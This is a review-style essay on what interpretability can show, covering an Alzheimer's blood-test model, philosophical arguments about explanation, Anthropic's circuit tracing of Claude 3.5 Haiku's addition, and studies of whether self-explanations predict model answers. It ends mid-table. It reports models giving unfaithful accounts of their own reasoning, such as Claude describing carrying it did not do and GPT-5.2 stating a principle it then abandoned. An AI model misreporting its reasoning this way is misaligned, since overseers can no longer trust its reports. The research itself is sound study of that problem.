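Fragment length did better than chance, but the interval for its AUROC runs from barely useful to excellent. If about half of the 25 people were patients, a change in one patient's score could move the AUROC by as much as 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap a lot, so the study only weakly supports the companies' claim that length generalises better.

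These results are about people's blood, so the logistic regression would have scored 0.78 even if the attribution had been wrong about what Pleiades uses. As in the knot project, the researchers used the explanation to find a quantity and then tested it without the network.

Goodfire also looked up the genes near the selected regions and found some with a known or plausible connection to Alzheimer's. This adds little evidence, because Prima Mente had chosen the regions for their relevance to cell types involved in the disease, which made such genes likely to turn up.

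A more serious concern is that fragment length may differ between patients and healthy people for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as how their blood was handled. The longer a sample waits before a laboratory separates the plasma, the more white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples tended to wait longer than the others, a model could detect Alzheimer's by the delay, much as the COVID-19 networks detected the source of an X-ray. Other illnesses or medicines common among patients could also affect which cells die.

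The study has some protection against this. The researchers ranked the regions within each person instead of using the raw lengths, so a change that lengthened all fragments equally would make no difference. A change that affected some regions more than others could still change the rankings. The second cohort would expose a handling difference that existed only in the first, but not one that both shared. The classifier failed to detect Parkinson's disease in another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.51. This suggests that it isn't detecting brain disease in general, but it rules out a handling difference only if the Parkinson's samples had the same difference.

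The companies acknowledged that fragment length might reflect a confounder and said that establishing a biological mechanism would require experiments. They presented the study as a proof of concept and wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way.

### Why a perfect explanation would not be enough

Oh and Jin argue that even if Pleiades never made a mistake and researchers had a complete and accurate account of its workings, they would still not know how Alzheimer's changes the blood. In Oh and Jin's notation, reliability compares the model *h* with the outcomes of the phenomenon *f*, and faithfulness compares the explanation *g* with *h*. Neither comparison includes how *f* produces its outcomes, so even together they cannot show whether *h* works in the same way.

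They build the argument from three cases. The COVID-19 networks are the easiest case because their shortcuts failed at other hospitals. Suppose instead that a shortcut worked in every population anyone could test, with patients' positioning always matching their diagnosis. A model that used positioning and a model that used signs of disease would then make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. A sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients could, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone would have to create the case, for example by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike, which requires already knowing something about the disease or how the ward takes its images.

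In the last case, the model takes no shortcut and is right about every possible input. Suppose someone adds one log to a woodpile on the first day, two on the second, and so on. A model that computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the exact number of logs after *n* days. A faithful explanation of this model would describe multiplying two numbers and halving the result, which is not how the woodpile grows. Another model might add the logs day by day, as the person does. Both models are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations, but only the second model's explanation also describes how the woodpile grows. Knowing that a model is reliable and its explanation is faithful is therefore not enough to tell whether the explanation is also true of the world.

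One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that it has to work the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model can describe the world. But people built in that structure when they designed the model, so they did not learn it from the explanation. The model may still work differently from the phenomenon below the level of detail they specified.

They distinguish how-actually claims, which state how a phenomenon in fact works, from how-possibly claims, which describe a way it might work. A reliable model and a faithful explanation can still support a how-possibly claim, but only with support from outside the model. A description of what Pleiades uses becomes a candidate hypothesis about Alzheimer's once it fits with existing biology, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or leads to a test.

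Few scientists would dispute this in principle, and Oh and Jin say that researchers would not normally publish a mechanism on the strength of an attribution. The argument is most useful against the hope that better interpretability methods will eventually make outside evidence unnecessary. A complete wiring diagram of Pleiades would describe the model much better, but it would not answer the question about blood handling.

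### The link between the model and its target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan also thinks outside evidence is decisive, but draws a more optimistic conclusion about opaque models. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, limits understanding. She defines link uncertainty in terms of "the amount, kind, and quality of scientific and empirical evidence" connecting a model to its target (quoted in Boge and Mosig's *Put it to the Test*, 2025). Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Whether the model helps us understand segregation depends on whether evidence about real people's housing choices supports it, not on how a programmer implements it.

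Boge and Mosig object that good evidence for the link is not enough. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 known structures, so it is closely connected to the evidence. But its predictions don't explain how a protein folds. They think scientists also need explanations of what such a model has learned, although they add that Sullivan may largely agree.

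The knot project supports Sullivan's view of opacity, since nobody had to understand the network's inner workings to prove the theorem. It also shows that the kind of evidence matters more than the amount. Software had calculated the invariants of millions of knots, without the uncertainty of a medical diagnosis, and the first conjecture fitted this data but was false. In the Alzheimer's study, data from 25 people in a second cohort reduced link uncertainty more than the analysis of Pleiades' activations did, although the researchers used that analysis to identify which link to test.

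### What a model can reveal about the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more hopeful about learning from the model itself. They agree that a network's weights and units usually correspond to nothing in the world. But training pushes the network as a whole towards the best possible predictor, which statisticians can define. For a model that minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. Researchers can therefore use a good model to approximate the answer to any question they could answer with the best predictor.

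Their example is a researcher who wants to know how students' mathematics grades vary with their grades in Portuguese. A straight-line model gives a direct answer, an increase of 0.77 points in mathematics for each point in Portuguese, but its average squared error is 16.0. A network that uses all the information about the students, such as their age and their parents' education, reduces the error to 8.9 but has no single number for Portuguese. The researcher can still get an answer from the network, because

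E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]

where *Y* is the mathematics grade, *X*ₚ is the Portuguese grade, *X* is everything known about a student, *m* is the best predictor, and E[· | *X*ₚ] is the average over students with that Portuguese grade. In practice, the researcher uses the trained network in place of *m*. If three students have 12 in Portuguese and the network predicts 10, 11 and 15 for them in mathematics, the estimate for a grade of 12 is their average, which is also 12.

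The answer needs a margin of error because the network differs from the best predictor and the average covers a limited number of students. In the example, the estimates were fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and poor outside that range, where there were few students. The students in the average must also be realistic. Many attribution methods combine feature values that never occur together, which can help an auditor look for faults but is little use for learning about real students. Averaging over realistic cases also correctly gives no effect to a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome.

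This approach recovers associations. It can show that students who do well in Portuguese also tend to do well in mathematics, but not whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise their mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore do not contradict Oh and Jin, who target claims about causes and mechanisms.

Interventions are where the two accounts come closest to disagreeing. Freiesleben and colleagues note that if a model also correctly predicts what happens when people deliberately change the inputs, explanations of it can describe causal effects in the world. A researcher could use such a model to learn what the lessons would achieve, even if it worked nothing like a student's mind. Oh and Jin can reply that the results of interventions are the kind of outside evidence they ask for. That seems right, but it also means that good enough reliability tests can establish some causal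 claims, provided the tests include experiments and the claims are about what an intervention does rather than how it works.

Neither the knot project nor the Alzheimer's study needed to estimate an association through the network. Once the mathematicians had the slope, they could plot it against the signature, and once Goodfire had fragment length, it could compare the lengths in patients and healthy people directly. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model for inference when there is a more reliable way to compute the answer. Inference through a model is better suited to cases where the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is expensive or slow to measure.

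### What would settle the biomarker claim

Mathematicians could settle the knot claim with a proof because they can reason from the definition of a knot to every knot. Alzheimer's disease has no such definition, so people need evidence instead, and how much they need depends on which claim they want to make. The claim that Pleiades relies on fragment length is about a model, and editing the fragments would test it. The claim that fragment length can detect Alzheimer's is about an association in patients, and the claim that the disease changes fragment length is about a cause.

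Boge and Mosig propose that researchers treat any hypothesis they get from an explanation as a competitor to other hypotheses, and look for evidence that only one of them predicts. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *E*:

[P(*H*|*E*) − P(*H*|not *E*)] / [P(*H*|*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*)]

Here P(*H*|*E*) is the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence turns up, and P(*H*|not *E*) is its probability if the evidence does not. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the hypothesis does nothing to explain the evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the disease changes fragment length, and suppose for simplicity that blood handling is the only alternative and that the two are equally likely at the start. A much larger study at the same clinics, with the same procedures, would probably find a difference in length under either hypothesis. If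 the chance of finding it is 0.9 under both, the probability of *H* stays at 0.5 whatever the result, and the measure is 0. The study would narrow the confidence intervals but would not help anyone choose between the hypotheses.

Now suppose one laboratory processes every sample in the same way and in random order, without its staff knowing who is ill. If the disease causes the difference, the difference should remain, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If handling causes it, it should disappear, so the probability of still finding it might be 0.1. Finding the difference would raise the probability of *H* from 0.5 to 0.9, and not finding it would lower that probability to 0.1, so the measure is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A small study of this kind could therefore be more informative than a large one of the other kind.

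In drug research, one explanation of a model's predictions was checked against outside evidence. Researchers had trained models to predict which molecules act on two biological targets instead of one. An attribution method based on Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, highlighted a caffeine structure inside some of these molecules. The researchers then searched the literature and found an independent study in which different molecules, also built around caffeine, acted on the same two targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that the link to caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. That is a little strong, since searching for supporting studies is a weaker test than running a new experiment that could fail. They suggest such an experiment, which would compare the behavior of many varied molecules with and without the caffeine structure.

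For Alzheimer's, a how-actually claim would need still more evidence. Researchers would have to find out which cells release the unusual fragments, whether fragment lengths change within a person as the disease develops, and whether changing the suspected process in living cells changes the fragments. A blood test does not strictly require any of this, because a reliable association is enough to detect a disease.

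But an association that nobody can explain may stop working without warning. Boge and Mosig recall that the British navy gave its sailors lemons against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. The remedy worked, then failed unpredictably for more than a century, because boiling the juice or storing it in copper tubes made it much less effective. A test based on fragment length could fail similarly if a hospital changed how it stored blood, and doctors who did not know why the test worked would have trouble finding out why it had stopped.

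## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which they can't do with a diagnosis from Pleiades. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, the problem 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the computation inside the network and found a different method. One path estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95.

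### A readable substitute for the network

Claude is a transformer. Its attention layers move information from one word or symbol to another, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. A neuron in an MLP typically responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the team replaced the MLPs with a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder. The version for Claude has 30 million units, called features. Each feature reads the network's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

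*ŷ*ⱼ = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ holds the activations of the features that read at layer *i*, *W*ᵢⱼ holds the weights of their contributions to layer *j*, and the sum runs over all layers up to *j*. Training minimizes the difference between *ŷ*ⱼ and the real MLP's output, *y*ⱼ, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. On average, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at each position.

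For each prompt, the team then builds an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the likely outputs, and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is how strongly *s* pushes on *t*. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. The arithmetic is this simple only because the team holds attention fixed at whatever pattern it had on that prompt.

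A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program ranks the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and removes the least influential. The usual settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers label the features by hand and group those that play the same role.

### Following 36 + 59 through the graph

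The team ran Claude on all 10,000 addition problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits shows up as a regular grid.

For 36 + 59, the size estimate starts from features for numbers of roughly the right size, such as one for adding something near 57. These feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path starts from features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9. These feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, the closest number with the right last digit is the correct sum, so this method needs no carrying.

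The team calls the features in the middle of each path lookup tables, because they work like memorised addition facts. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs this extra step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers, and let *f*(*x*, *y*) be its total input minus its threshold. Each number contributes separately to the total, so

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

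If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

The team traced the answer 95 in the conversation where Claude explained itself, to check whether it had used a different method there than for the bare sum. They found the same features in both.

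### What the interventions changed

The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, the team first settled the labels and groups of features, then changed those groups in Claude itself. They suppressed a group by setting its features to the negative of their normal values, which is a stronger change than switching them off.

| Change made in Claude | Effect |
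|---|---|
| Suppress "ends in 6" | Answer becomes 98; features for sums near 92 mostly unaffected |
| Suppress "ends in 9" | Answer becomes 91 |
| Suppress the rough size of either number | Size estimate weakens; last-digit path unaffected |
| Suppress the 6 + 9 lookup feature | Likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Replace 6 + 9 with 9 + 9 in a citation | Predicted year changes from 1995 to 1998 |

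The results support two largely separate paths, though Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The first result looks as if Claude had added 9 to itself, but by the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it didn't.

The citation in the last row was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The volume's year is 1959 + 36, and the feature for 6 + 9 helped Claude predict it. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. These cases support the label "6 + 9" better than more sums would, because neither text is written as an addition problem.

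The technique guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer have to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers, which could have contradicted the graph.

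### What the method misses

The addition case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the substitute is imperfect. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, a substitute running without corrections predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases. Error nodes make up the difference in a graph, but nobody can interpret them. Even with corrections, the substitute responds differently from the original when researchers change a feature. The effects are similar one layer later but differ more in the layers after that.

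Holding attention fixed leaves another gap in the graph. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature that marks text following "(b)". It did not show how Claude recognised 1945 as the right option, because that step depended on attention.

The graphs also depend on human judgement. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it takes a few hours to understand a graph for a prompt of only tens of words. People can get the labels wrong. When the team labelled addition features from examples of ordinary text, they mistook a 6 + 9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. They found the mistake in the plots of all 10,000 problems, but no such complete set of inputs exists for a feature about, say, refusing a request. Ameisen and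 colleagues found no automatic way of grouping features that covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the work.

### Lookup tables or a dial?

Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tried it on a mechanism that researchers already understood. A joint review by five organisations, whose contributors include Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though error nodes often blocked the trace.

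The review also questions the lookup tables. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that language models represent numbers along a helix, which lets them add by rotation. On a dial with ten positions, for example, turning 6 steps and then 9 more ends at 5. Graphs of the same task show separate features for different combinations of inputs, and the reviewers suspect that the substitute breaks a smooth shape into pieces. They add that a graph records one run, so it can show how a model computes one particular sum but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

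*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the general problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a small network that computes in two steps whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The substitute gave the right outputs but computed them straight from the inputs, skipping the intermediate step. Training encourages this because the penalty falls mainly on active features, and a feature that is already active can contribute to later layers while adding little to the penalty.

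If Claude added by rotation, its explanation would still be wrong, because rotation doesn't involve carrying either. A more serious worry is that the analysis skipped a step, since carrying a 1 is an intermediate step that it could have missed.

### Did Claude carry the 1 after all?

Claude's explanation was partly right. The graph contains a memorised fact about 6 + 9, but the fact is that the sum ends in 5, not that it is 15. The graph has no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits, but it is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that Claude didn't use those steps.

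The changed answers don't show whether Claude carries, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1, so the schoolbook method would predict 98 and 1998 too. A better test would replace the 6 + 9 feature with one for 2 + 3, which also gives a last digit of 5 but carries nothing. The answer should then fall to 85 if Claude carries, but stay at 95 if it combines a size estimate with a last digit. The best published evidence against carrying is that the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact when the team suppressed the last digits, since the schoolbook method requires adding the ones before finishing the tens.

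Researchers have looked for a carry more directly in other models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to read carries from the activations of Llama-3-8B, though the model may not use them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether models use a carry by copying activations from one problem into another. If some activations hold only the carry, copying them from 31 + 52 into 36 + 59 should change the answer from 95 to 85. The researchers seemed at first to find such activations in the middle layers of a Llama model, but the method failed completely when they paired problems at random. *Parasite Features* (2026) concludes that the carry feature in this task changes the answer through spurious pathways, so its effect is not evidence that the model carries.

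*The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carries from mistakes instead. The study would count an answer of 85 as a lost carry, assuming that the model had added the digits correctly. But a size estimate of 89 combined with a last digit of 5 would also give 85. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for each digit position and suggests that separate mechanisms handle carries. Some models may therefore compute a carry, but none of these studies examined Claude. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, there is good evidence that the explanation left out the size estimate, and weaker evidence that the model did not carry. Whether the explanation also misdescribes Claude's reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning.

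### Could Claude have known better?

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. It learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and nothing required it to learn to describe the resulting method. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

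Claude could in principle have used the features for 6 + 9 and for sums near 92 when it wrote its explanation, because attention can carry information from earlier positions to later ones. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal process helped to cause what the report says. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the model to have represented its own state before or while reporting it, and excludes any report that the model could have inferred from its earlier outputs. Claude's explanation fails the last requirement, because anyone who saw "36 + 59 = 95" could have written it.

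Training may improve such reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and the models learned to describe features that were not in the training data. The paper attributes this to privileged access, a model's advantage in explaining its own internals. However, the researchers chose each feature and gave it to the model, whereas Claude would have had to find the features behind its own answer. The training descriptions also came from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, so a model could learn any labelling mistakes in them.

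In earlier experiments, Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept to their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this does not establish that models can track changes to their internal states. Claude could have given a more accurate answer without that ability, by saying that it did not know how it had reached 95 and offering carrying as a way to check the result.

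### What people can say about their own arithmetic

People may also be wrong about how they add. Participants in *Give or Take*, a study of mental arithmetic, said they had solved additions by remembering the answer 63% of the time, counting 24% of the time and transforming the problem 10% of the time. But psychologists disagree about whether adults remember sums like 2 + 3 or count so fast that they don't notice. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the counting theory against its critics. According to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, most children over ten report that they retrieve such answers without counting. Yet the study found that a brain response to the size of very small sums grew stronger with age, which it interprets as evidence that counting had become automatic.

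Someone who adds 36 + 59 by carrying has to keep the 15 and the carried 1 in mind, so they can usually report them afterwards. Claude gave its answer in one word and had no written steps to look back on. If it had written out the carrying first, researchers could have edited those steps to see whether the answer changed.

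## Do explanations help predict what a language model will do?

Tracing a short prompt through Claude takes a specialist a few hours, so researchers can't check many self-explanations that way. A faster test, called simulatability, doesn't require examining the model's internals. If an explanation correctly states what an answer depended on, someone who has read it should be better at predicting the model's answers to slightly different questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models' self-explanations improved these predictions, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no benefit from three tools that read a model's activations. Both groups used language models to make the predictions. Language models can make thousands of them, but people may not learn the same things from an explanation.

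### Measuring the gain

Suppose a model has judged that a patient has heart disease and given its reasons. The observer, which both groups call the predictor, reads the patient's description and the model's answer. It then reads about another patient, who differs only in age, and predicts what the model will answer for that patient. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure the normalized simulatability gain:

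gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A gain of 1 means every prediction became correct, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse. A rise from 94% to 96% also gives 0.33, but a few lucky guesses could produce it because there were so few errors to begin with.

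The result depends on how the researchers change the question. If the change is too large, the predictor has to know how the model would answer questions about things the explanation doesn't cover. For example, a model may answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. This explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. Arbitrary edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems in most of their tests by pairing real records that differed in at most two features.

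### Self-explanations on seven yes-or-no tasks

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. From these, the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a savings product. The seventh dataset asks whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Five language models tried to predict the tested models' answers.

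Self-explanations helped for all 18 models, reducing prediction errors by amounts ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For Gemma 3 4B, the predictors' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Its explanations helped predict its answers even though those answers were little better than chance, at about 53% correct on the six tasks with known answers.

The gain varied widely between tasks. Across all models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the self-driving car. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the car task was −30.4%, which means the predictors did worse with the explanations than without them.

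Explanations helped better predictors less. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, closing 34% of the gap to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, closing 23% of the gap. A more capable predictor can work out more from the question and answer alone, so the explanation adds less.

### Does the model know something others don't?

Explanations might improve predictions partly by making the model's original answer seem well founded, which any sensible explanation could do, even one unrelated to how the model reached that answer. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. In pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%.

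To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations produced average gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the family of the model being predicted, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for self-explanations. The advantage of self-explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which was statistically significant in every family. Another model's explanation of its own answer therefore provided most of the gain, either because the explanations had a general effect on the predictors or because different models use similar criteria.

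One example shows where the remaining advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a low salary would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and entry-level job were poor for someone with her education. The researchers then gave her a postgraduate degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction to say she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

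Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, and conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Sonnet was explaining its own prediction and had not seen how GPT-5.2 answered other questions about employees. An outsider who had seen a few hundred of those answers might have learned that GPT-5.2 weighs time at the company heavily. GPT-5.2 could also have stated a general opinion about why employees leave, which would help with both predictions even if it didn't describe how GPT-5.2 made the first one.

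### Explanations that misled every predictor

In 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is a little strong, because the predictors may already have been wrong before reading them. But some of the explanations clearly pointed to the wrong answer.

In one scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. The stated principle still favoured continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason for its first choice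 and made the same switch.

The victims' gender may not explain the change in the answer, even though nothing else differed between the versions. Each model answered each version only once, and a nearly undecided model may change its answer by chance. To measure the effect of this inconsistency, the team asked two of the open models the same questions repeatedly. Predicting Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question could have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the shortfall.

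Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced another misleading explanation on the income task. It predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. The explanation didn't mention her race or marital status, but Sonnet changed its prediction when the researchers described her as black and divorced instead. Because they changed both details at once, this example doesn't show which one mattered.

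Across the income task as a whole, changing a sensitive characteristic (race, sex or age) did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing the person's education did. For breast cancer, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy had the largest effect, making a highly misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely.

### Three tools that read activations

A model may leave things out of its self-explanation, whether or not it could report them. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn a model's activations into something people can read, without relying on the model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools.

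A sparse autoencoder, like the one Goodfire used on Pleiades, describes the activations at one position in a text as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d*ᵢ is pattern *i*, *a*ᵢ is how strongly the pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Training brings the sum as close to *h* as possible while keeping nearly all the *a*ᵢ at zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which each pattern is strongest and labels the pattern, for example "chocolate in recipes". For each word, the user sees the labels of the active patterns.

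An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers, often because an instruction in the prompt determined them. The question can influence the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply concerning electronic locks, it confidently invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

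The same paper introduces natural-language autoencoders, which need neither questions nor known answers. One language model, *V*, turns the activations *h* into a few short paragraphs. Another, *R*, has to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Both models start as copies of the one under study. Nothing in the formula requires the text to make sense to people, so the team first trained the models on summaries written by Claude. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

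If activations can be rebuilt accurately from a text, the text as a whole contains information about them, but individual statements in it can still be false. In a test on a rhyme about a rabbit, the text quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. On average, deleting true statements reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than individual statements, especially themes that recur at several positions.

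The researchers also tested the planned rhyme by changing the model's activations. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line, which ends in "grab it", the text suggested that Claude was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, used *R* to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at that point. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the autoencoder's text was more than a plausible guess about the rhyme.

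### Why Gemma misread a function

To compare the tools, Karvonen and colleagues needed many behaviours whose causes they could test, so they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE. It starts from real conversations between users and chatbots, and a smaller number of tasks that involve tools or special instructions. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 then looks for an unexpected behaviour in the answers, suggests possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and collects 30 new answers after every edit. Another language model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using the same yes-or-no question throughout.

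One user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second number. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind of mistake.

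Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The calculation was the same, so the names must have misled Gemma. Further edits made the explanation more precise:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters named "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Parameters named "max" and "offset" | 7% |
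| Parameters named "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added explaining what the parameters do | 73% |

The mistake mostly depended on a pair of names that suggested upper and lower limits. The rest of the script didn't matter, and even a comment giving the correct explanation helped only a little. This is a well-tested account of which parts of the prompt affected Gemma's answer. It doesn't describe the computation inside Gemma that led from the names to the mistake, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim it does.

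### What the tools added

The team turned the edits into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had considered each edit worth trying. The team also removed claims that were vague, combined several changes, or gave different results when repeated, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

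A predictor then read the original conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
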